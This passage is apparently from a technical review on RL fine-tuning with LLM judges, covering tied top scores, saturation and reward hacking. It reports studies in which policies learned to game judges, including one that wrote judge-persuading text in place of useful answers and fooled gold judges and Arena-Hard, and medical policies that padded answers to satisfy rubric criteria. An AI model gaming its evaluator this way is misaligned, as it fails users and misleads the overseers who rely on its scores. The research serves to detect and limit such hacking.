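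*ODRPO* is an exception in this literature because it was designed for noisy 1–10 ratings from language models. It splits each rating into ordinal parts to limit how much a noisy rating distorts the group's statistics. Equal ratings have equal parts, so the method can't separate tied answers.

### Why a random order can help in mathematics

In one mathematics experiment, Niu and colleagues ranked correct answers above wrong ones but ordered the answers within each category at random. Average accuracy was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with the random order and 38.0% with the ranking model. Most of the ranking model's gain over GRPO therefore didn't require information about which correct answer was better.

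A safeguard in RLRR may explain this. For mathematics, the method adds a small bonus for rank to the usual reward for a correct answer. If the answer is correct, it then raises any advantage below −0.001 to −0.001. In an all-correct group of eight, the top four answers get between +0.47 and +1.12 with standard normalization, and the rest get almost zero. If the order is random, each answer's expected advantage is about +0.45. If the control kept the safeguard, it in effect reinforced correct answers in general, much as AVSPO does. Chance could also explain part of the 1.2-point gain.

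This safeguard needs a separate check of correctness, which judge ratings don't provide. Treating every 10 as correct would also protect wrong answers that the judge rated 10. *The Peril of Preference* (Garg and Venkatesh, 2025) proposes a baseline with a minimum quality threshold, because GRPO can reward a failed answer for scoring higher than other failures. Among scores of 1, 1, 1 and 3, for example, the 3 gets an advantage of +1.73. A threshold could prevent this and would distinguish a group of all 2s from a group of all 10s, but it would not distinguish one 10 from another.

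### Eight 10s, three of them poor

If the judge gives all eight answers to a prompt a 10 but three of them are poor, the equal scores hide a real difference in quality. Treating answers alike does little harm in mathematics when all of them are correct, because the group offers no further information about correctness.

| Method | Advantage of the five good answers | Advantage of the three poor answers |
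|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamic sampling | group discarded | group discarded |
| RL-ZVP | positive, varies by token | positive, varies by token |
| AVSPO, seven virtual rewards | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| GOPO, arbitrary order | −2 to +2, average 0 | −2 to +2, average 0 |
| GRPO, if the judge gave the poor answers a 9 | +0.77 | −1.29 |

Skipping the group leaves the poor answers about as likely as before. RL-ZVP and AVSPO reinforce both the good and the poor answers, and RL-ZVP may even favour a poor answer if the policy was more uncertain while generating it. With an arbitrary order, only one of the 56 possible splits into five higher-ranked and three lower-ranked answers puts all five good answers above all three poor ones.

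Reinforcing everything does not simply make all the answers more likely, because their probabilities must add up to 1. If every answer that the policy might write gets a 10, equal advantages cancel out on average:

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Each update still reinforces the eight answers that the policy happened to sample, which adds noise and can narrow the range of its answers. If some possible answers would score below 10, the average update is no longer zero and reinforces the answers that get a 10. This is useful when a 10 reliably means a good answer. But if a misleading trait makes a 10 more likely, the average update reinforces that trait too.

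Of these methods, only skipping prompts in advance, as GRESO does, avoids generating and judging answers whose scores would tie. Le and colleagues found that generating answers took about half the time of a training step, so skipping could save a lot of time, but their accuracy results show that the loss in accuracy can outweigh this saving. Dynamic sampling needs fewer update steps but more answers and judge calls. RL-ZVP, AVSPO and GOPO need no extra answers or ratings.

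None of these methods adds information about which of the answers scored 10 is better, although RL-ZVP adds information about the policy's uncertainty. AVSPO and forced ranks also make tied groups appear to provide a useful training signal. Niu and colleagues report that RLRR uses 100% of its data, but this means only that every group produces an advantage. Finding the three poor answers requires the same judge, using a different procedure, or another model to examine the answers again. A developer could limit the extra judging by rechecking only the groups that tie at the top.

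## Experiments that check the training judge against a stronger judge

Separating answers tied at 10 is worthwhile only if the new distinctions reflect quality. If they instead reflect the judge's bias toward long or confident answers, the policy learns to exploit the judge. To check for this, researchers have a stronger "gold" judge grade the policy's answers at intervals during training. The results bear on whether saturation hides, encourages, or limits reward hacking.

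### The case for each view

Saturation can hide reward hacking because the reward stays the same when a policy switches between kinds of answer that the judge scores equally. If a policy gradually replaces careful answers with padded ones and the judge gives both a 10, the average reward stays at 10. The developer can't tell from the reward curve whether the policy is still writing careful answers.

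Saturation may invite hacking because a judge that gives a 10 to anything acceptable rewards a superficial answer as much as a careful one. On many prompts the policy lacks the knowledge to answer carefully, while superficial answers may work on nearly all of them, so they are the easier way to raise the average score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this argument about lists of criteria, where a response can get the same credit for reminding a patient to drink water as for correctly deciding how urgently the patient needs care, though only the decision takes clinical reasoning.

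Saturation might also limit reward hacking. Once all eight answers in a group tie at 10, GRPO stops reinforcing whatever raises the judge's score, so the top of a coarse scale would act as a crude stopping rule. If the developer replaces the 10s with expected scores such as 9.93 and 9.95, the reinforcement resumes, because GRPO makes full-sized updates from even tiny differences.

A calculation helps to compare the cost of a tie with the cost of a wrong ranking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, asked which of a judge's errors do the most damage. They start from a standard formula for the best policy when training maximizes the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

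π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and a smaller β means stronger optimization. Suppose the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The judge's scores have the same even spread but may put the answers in the wrong order. The average true quality of the trained policy's answers is then

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where q(u) is the true quality of an answer that the judge scores at u. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. At β = 0.1, the tenth of answers that the judge scores highest make up 63% of the trained policy's output, and the lowest-scoring half make up less than 1%. Errors among the top-rated answers therefore matter far more than errors among the poor ones.

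This result assumes that scores never tie, but the formula for the best policy also covers ties. Equal rewards multiply the starting probabilities by the same factor, so training doesn't change how common tied answers are relative to one another. Suppose a judge scores everything correctly except the best fifth of answers. As optimization gets stronger, the average quality of the trained policy approaches a limit that depends on how the judge scores that fifth.

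| Judge's treatment of the best fifth | Limit of average quality, as a percentile of the starting policy's answers |
|---|---|
| Ranks them correctly | 100th |
| Gives them all the top score | 90th |
| Ranks them in reverse | 80th |

Giving two responses the same score may miss a chance to improve the policy, but it also avoids giving the worse response a higher reward. Breaking the tie helps if the judge's finer preferences are right more often than wrong.

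The 90th-percentile limit is based on the assumption that the answers with the top score really are the best ones. If a quarter of them were poor answers from around the 10th percentile, the limit would be the 70th percentile. The formula also describes only the best possible policy under the reward, not how a real policy develops during training. A real policy may learn a superficial way to get the top score before it learns a sound one, and poor answers could then make up far more than a quarter of its output.

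### Top scores from judges of every size

The experiment by Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, shows what happens when a policy reaches the ceiling under a judge weaker than the gold judge. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated answers to a wide range of chat prompts on a scale from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples. They used these examples to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others, with up to 8 billion parameters, reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores.

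Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained with GRPO, using the training judge's expected score as the reward. At different points in training, both the training judge and the gold judge graded each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got a 9, the highest possible score, from those judges. Using the expected score evidently doesn't prevent saturation, because a judge that is certain of a 9 assigns almost no probability to other ratings. The gold judge's scores for these policies rose to a peak and then fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but every policy showed severe reward hacking by the end.

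A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent the fall either. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the 14-billion-parameter judge and a Llama policy, and the policy exploited the judge at every weight.

The usual test on fixed answers would not have predicted which judges failed. The next table shows how closely each judge's ratings agreed with the gold judge's, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

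| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies, according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High scores |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
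| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

The judge with the best agreement led to reward hacking, while the 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned the gold judge's reasoning did not, at least according to the gold judge.

### Policies that also won over the gold judge

The high scores in that table were misleading. Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to the maximum training reward, and the gold judge's scores rose with it, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it no longer did what users asked. Instead, it wrote text that made useless answers look to the judge as if they deserved high scores.

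The gold judge already had instructions to check for such text and rate it very poorly. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target the text they had seen, but the judge still gave high scores. The outputs also got high scores from a judge that played no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, this small policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two policies scored lower on the benchmark.

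In another run, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge compared every pair of answers in each group instead of rating each answer separately, which took about six times as long. The policy still learned to write for the judge, and by doing so it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts. If every answer in a group contains text aimed at the judge, the judge may pick the most persuasive one.

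In light of these runs, a falling gold score is still good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rising one doesn't show that the answers are better. The training judges had learned to reason like the gold judge and may have inherited its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit one could exploit the other. Reading a sample of answers would have exposed the problem at once. GPT-4.1, the outside judge, and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so GPT-4.1's verdicts don't show whether a gold judge from another developer would be harder to fool.

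### What the training curve does and doesn't reveal

The training judge's score can stay flat at its ceiling while quality falls, as the runs with non-reasoning judges show. The score can be just as misleading while it is still rising. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of yes-or-no criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, or gpt-oss-120b. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a panel of gold judges and applied the same criteria.

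With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel's scores peaked partway through training, but the training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint. A developer who waited for the reward to level off would have trained for too long. On HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, the medical policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at its last checkpoint.

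In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report scores much closer to the ceiling. They trained Qwen3 models with 16 answers per prompt, lists of about 30 criteria and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from other benchmarks. On hard medical questions, the gold score of the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. The average reward on the training questions was 98%.

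The parallel run on science questions had a slightly lower training reward, 94.8%, but its gold score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%. So the run closer to the ceiling had less reward hacking.

The method that Yang, Guo and colleagues propose also shows how little we can learn from the average reward. At each training step, it ignores a random 30–50% of the criteria, the same ones for every answer in a group. This is meant to keep a shortcut that satisfies one criterion from reliably raising the reward.

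| 8B policy, average over steps 400–600 | Training reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 98.0% | 28.2% |
| Medical, half the criteria dropped | 97.6% | 30.1% |
| Science, all criteria | 94.8% | 50.4% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 95.7% | 57.4% |

The two science runs differ by less than one point in training reward but by seven points in quality. The medical difference is too small to trust. Two medical runs of a 4-billion-parameter policy, both with half the criteria dropped, had average gold scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, while the run with all the criteria scored 23.2%.

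The speed at which the reward rises may be more informative than its level. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies reached high rewards sooner and showed worse reward hacking with a judge trained to reason briefly (about 43 tokens) than with one that used about 200. When the judge was a Qwen3-4B without special training, its scores for the policies rose quickly, but the gold judge's scores improved little. The pointwise reward of the translation policy that ended up answering in English had also risen to near the ceiling early. A fast rise is a reason to read some of the answers, since it could also mean that the task is easy.

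Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They put the criteria into the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how likely the policy was to write the same answers without the criteria. The gap between the probabilities with and without the criteria shrinks as long as the policy is learning to meet the criteria. In all four main runs, this measure correlated strongly with the panel's score (between 0.91 and 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The method needs a list of criteria for each prompt, which a developer who uses a single overall rating may not have.

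A gold judge's model family matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions using Doubao-mini as the judge. On physicians' criteria that the training had not used, the policy's score fell by 28 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded it, but by only 8 when the grader was Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. The larger figure is probably more accurate, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts agree with physicians' almost as well as physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure).

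### Whether a lenient judge invites hacking

Mahmoud and colleagues directly measured how often a policy gains credit it doesn't deserve. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the previous checkpoint. They then calculated the importance-weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected. This is a cautious estimate because it counts only unanimous rejections.

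| Training judge | Criteria wrongly accepted before training | Undeserved share of new credit during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini was too lenient even before training, and the policy increasingly learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini would wrongly accept. Late in the medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit it gave was undeserved. It typically erred by accepting a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them, by assuming a claim that the answer never made, or by accepting content that was only roughly on topic. gpt-oss-120b made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

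*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the reward before training a policy on it, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

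As these incentives would suggest, training raised the policy's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the physicians' more general criteria, which cover whether the response handles the situation properly, from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became about four times as long. Its reply to a parent asking for help with a feverish baby was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

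Length alone doesn't explain the fall. Policies trained with half the token limit wrote answers 42% shorter and scored 27.1 on the physicians' general criteria, almost the same as with the full limit. A penalty for moving away from the starting model raised that score to 49.3, but only when the penalty was strong enough to stop most of the learning. The policy then scored 28.4 on the detailed criteria, not much above the starting model's 26.6.

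These experiments support the claim that leniency makes reward hacking more likely, but they don't show that saturation is necessary for it. When the researchers repeated the medical training and saved checkpoints, the average score on the general criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300, so nearly two-thirds of the decline came in the first sixth of the run.

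A policy can also exploit a reward whose judge applies every criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b against the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them. The trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

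About 90% of the weight in those lists of criteria went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to faults it should avoid. After training, answers met 42.5% of the criteria for required content, up from 27.6%. The reward was still far from its maximum, so answers could earn more by adding material.

The effect also depends on the task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges given no criteria preferred the untrained model in medicine, but the trained one almost every time in creative and practical writing. Summing criterion scores seems to have rewarded real improvements in those writing tasks.

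### Whether ties restrain it

If tied scores keep a policy from learning to exploit its judge's quirks, then making the reward coarser should reduce reward hacking, and putting more optimization pressure on the remaining score differences should increase it.

The runs by Liu and colleagues fit the second prediction but don't test it, because the study reports no matching run with whole-number ratings. Expected scores rarely tie exactly, so GRPO had differences to amplify even when the average score was practically 9. Those differences may have kept changing the policies after they had learned everything useful. Whole-number ratings would have tied far more often near the ceiling. A run using them might have stopped at a better policy, or the policy might have learned to exploit the same weaknesses before ties became common.

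Yang, Guo and colleagues tested the second prediction more directly with POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria that still separate the answers in a group. On the medical questions, its average gold score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% without any intervention. It also raised the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and the gold judge rejected from 40.4% to 42.2%. They suggest that the criteria on which answers still differ may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit. This is plausible, but the differences are smaller than the three-point gap between repeated runs of the same setting, and each method was run only once. Their version of POW3R also left out two features of the original.

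A reward can be close to its maximum on average without many ties, so the 98% in these medical runs doesn't mean the training signal had disappeared. If each of 30 equally weighted criteria had an independent 98% chance of acceptance, 55% of answers would get full marks, but all 16 answers in a group would do so in fewer than one in 10,000 groups. Real failures are more concentrated on certain prompts and criteria, which makes ties more common. Even so, a long list of criteria can still produce reward differences for the policy to learn from on most prompts when the average is near its maximum.

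*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes several comparisons of coarser and finer rewards. Its method, ProRubric, groups the criteria for each question into two to five broader requirements and gives credit for a requirement only if the answer fully satisfies it. The next table compares ProRubric with other scoring methods, using three training runs for each.

| Reward for medical answers | Physicians' general criteria | Detailed criteria |
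|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate yes-or-no criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Two to five requirements, yes or no | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Two to five requirements, each rated 0–3 | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One combined requirement, yes or no | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One rating from 1 to 10 for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Rating each broad requirement from 0 to 3 instead of yes or no neither clearly helped nor brought back the damage. Using a single yes-or-no verdict left about two-thirds of the groups tied. The policy trained on that verdict did as well as ProRubric on the physicians' general criteria and slightly worse on the detailed ones, which suggests that the extra ties reduced learning somewhat without protecting the policy. The paper doesn't report whether the tied groups had mostly passed or mostly failed, so they may not resemble groups in which every response scores 10.

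All the coarse rewards did better than the sum of separate criteria, which is the finest reward in the table because it can take many more values. This fits the idea of restraint, but a simpler explanation is that a judge reading the whole list together can refuse credit to an answer that mentions many small things but misses the main one, which a sum of separate verdicts can't do. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the single rating from 1 to 10 had a similar advantage over the sum, scoring 47.6 against 29.5 on the general criteria.

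Randomly dropping criteria makes the reward coarser, since a shorter list allows fewer possible scores. The improvement on science questions could therefore come partly from additional ties. But changing the selection at every step also makes shortcuts less reliable, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Better distinctions among the best answers

The training experiments in *Chasing the Tail* provide the strongest evidence for refining the top of the scale. GPT-4.1 first wrote a list of criteria for each prompt without seeing any answers, and strong answers often received the same score. The researchers then showed it two answers and asked it to add or revise criteria based on what distinguished them. For one medical question, two tied answers received different scores after GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

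Some versions used answers from a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while others used answers from an excellent one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from a varied set of excellent models. With four pairs, each round compared the two answers that scored highest on the current list of criteria. GPT-4.1-mini applied the finished criteria during GRPO training of Qwen3-8B-Base, and GPT-4.1 was the gold judge.

The first two columns of the table show how often the criteria ranked a pair of answers in the same order as GPT-4.1, counting ties as errors. The last two show results on medical questions after training. The win rate is against a stronger version of the same model.

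| Answers used to revise the criteria | Correct order, strong answers | Correct order, weaker answers | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| One excellent pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Four excellent pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Four excellent pairs, varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 35.1 |

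The original criteria ordered only 40.3% of the strong pairs correctly. If they were right at least half the time when they scored two answers differently, at least 19% of the strong pairs must have tied. Learning to separate excellent answers improved the trained policies considerably more than learning to separate good ones.

Revising the criteria with four varied pairs also delayed reward hacking. In longer runs on medical and financial questions, policies trained on the original criteria, or on criteria revised with only one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the criteria from four varied pairs kept their gains much longer, although they too eventually declined. This is evidence against the idea that finer distinctions always give a policy more incentive to exploit the judge's quirks.

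The design somewhat favours the revised criteria because GPT-4.1 both wrote them and judged the results. The policies also improved on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, so it is unlikely that they had only learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Accuracy among strong answers can't fully explain policy quality, since the varied pairs produced the best policy but slightly lower accuracy than the other four pairs.

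The new criteria also direct the judge to things it had not been asked to check, such as urgent imaging. An expected score is only a more precise measure of the same judge's opinion, including any bias in it. The experiment therefore supports adding relevant information to distinguish responses at the top of the scale, but it does not show whether measuring the old rating more precisely would help or harm.

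None of these five studies changes only how fine-grained a single overall rating is while tracking quality with a gold judge. Liu and colleagues used the expected score in all their pointwise runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest because it compares yes-or-no and 0–3 ratings for the same requirements, but judging by the reported results, those policies were not near the top of the scale on most prompts. The idea that ties restrain reward hacking therefore remains untested where it matters most, when nearly every answer already gets a 10.
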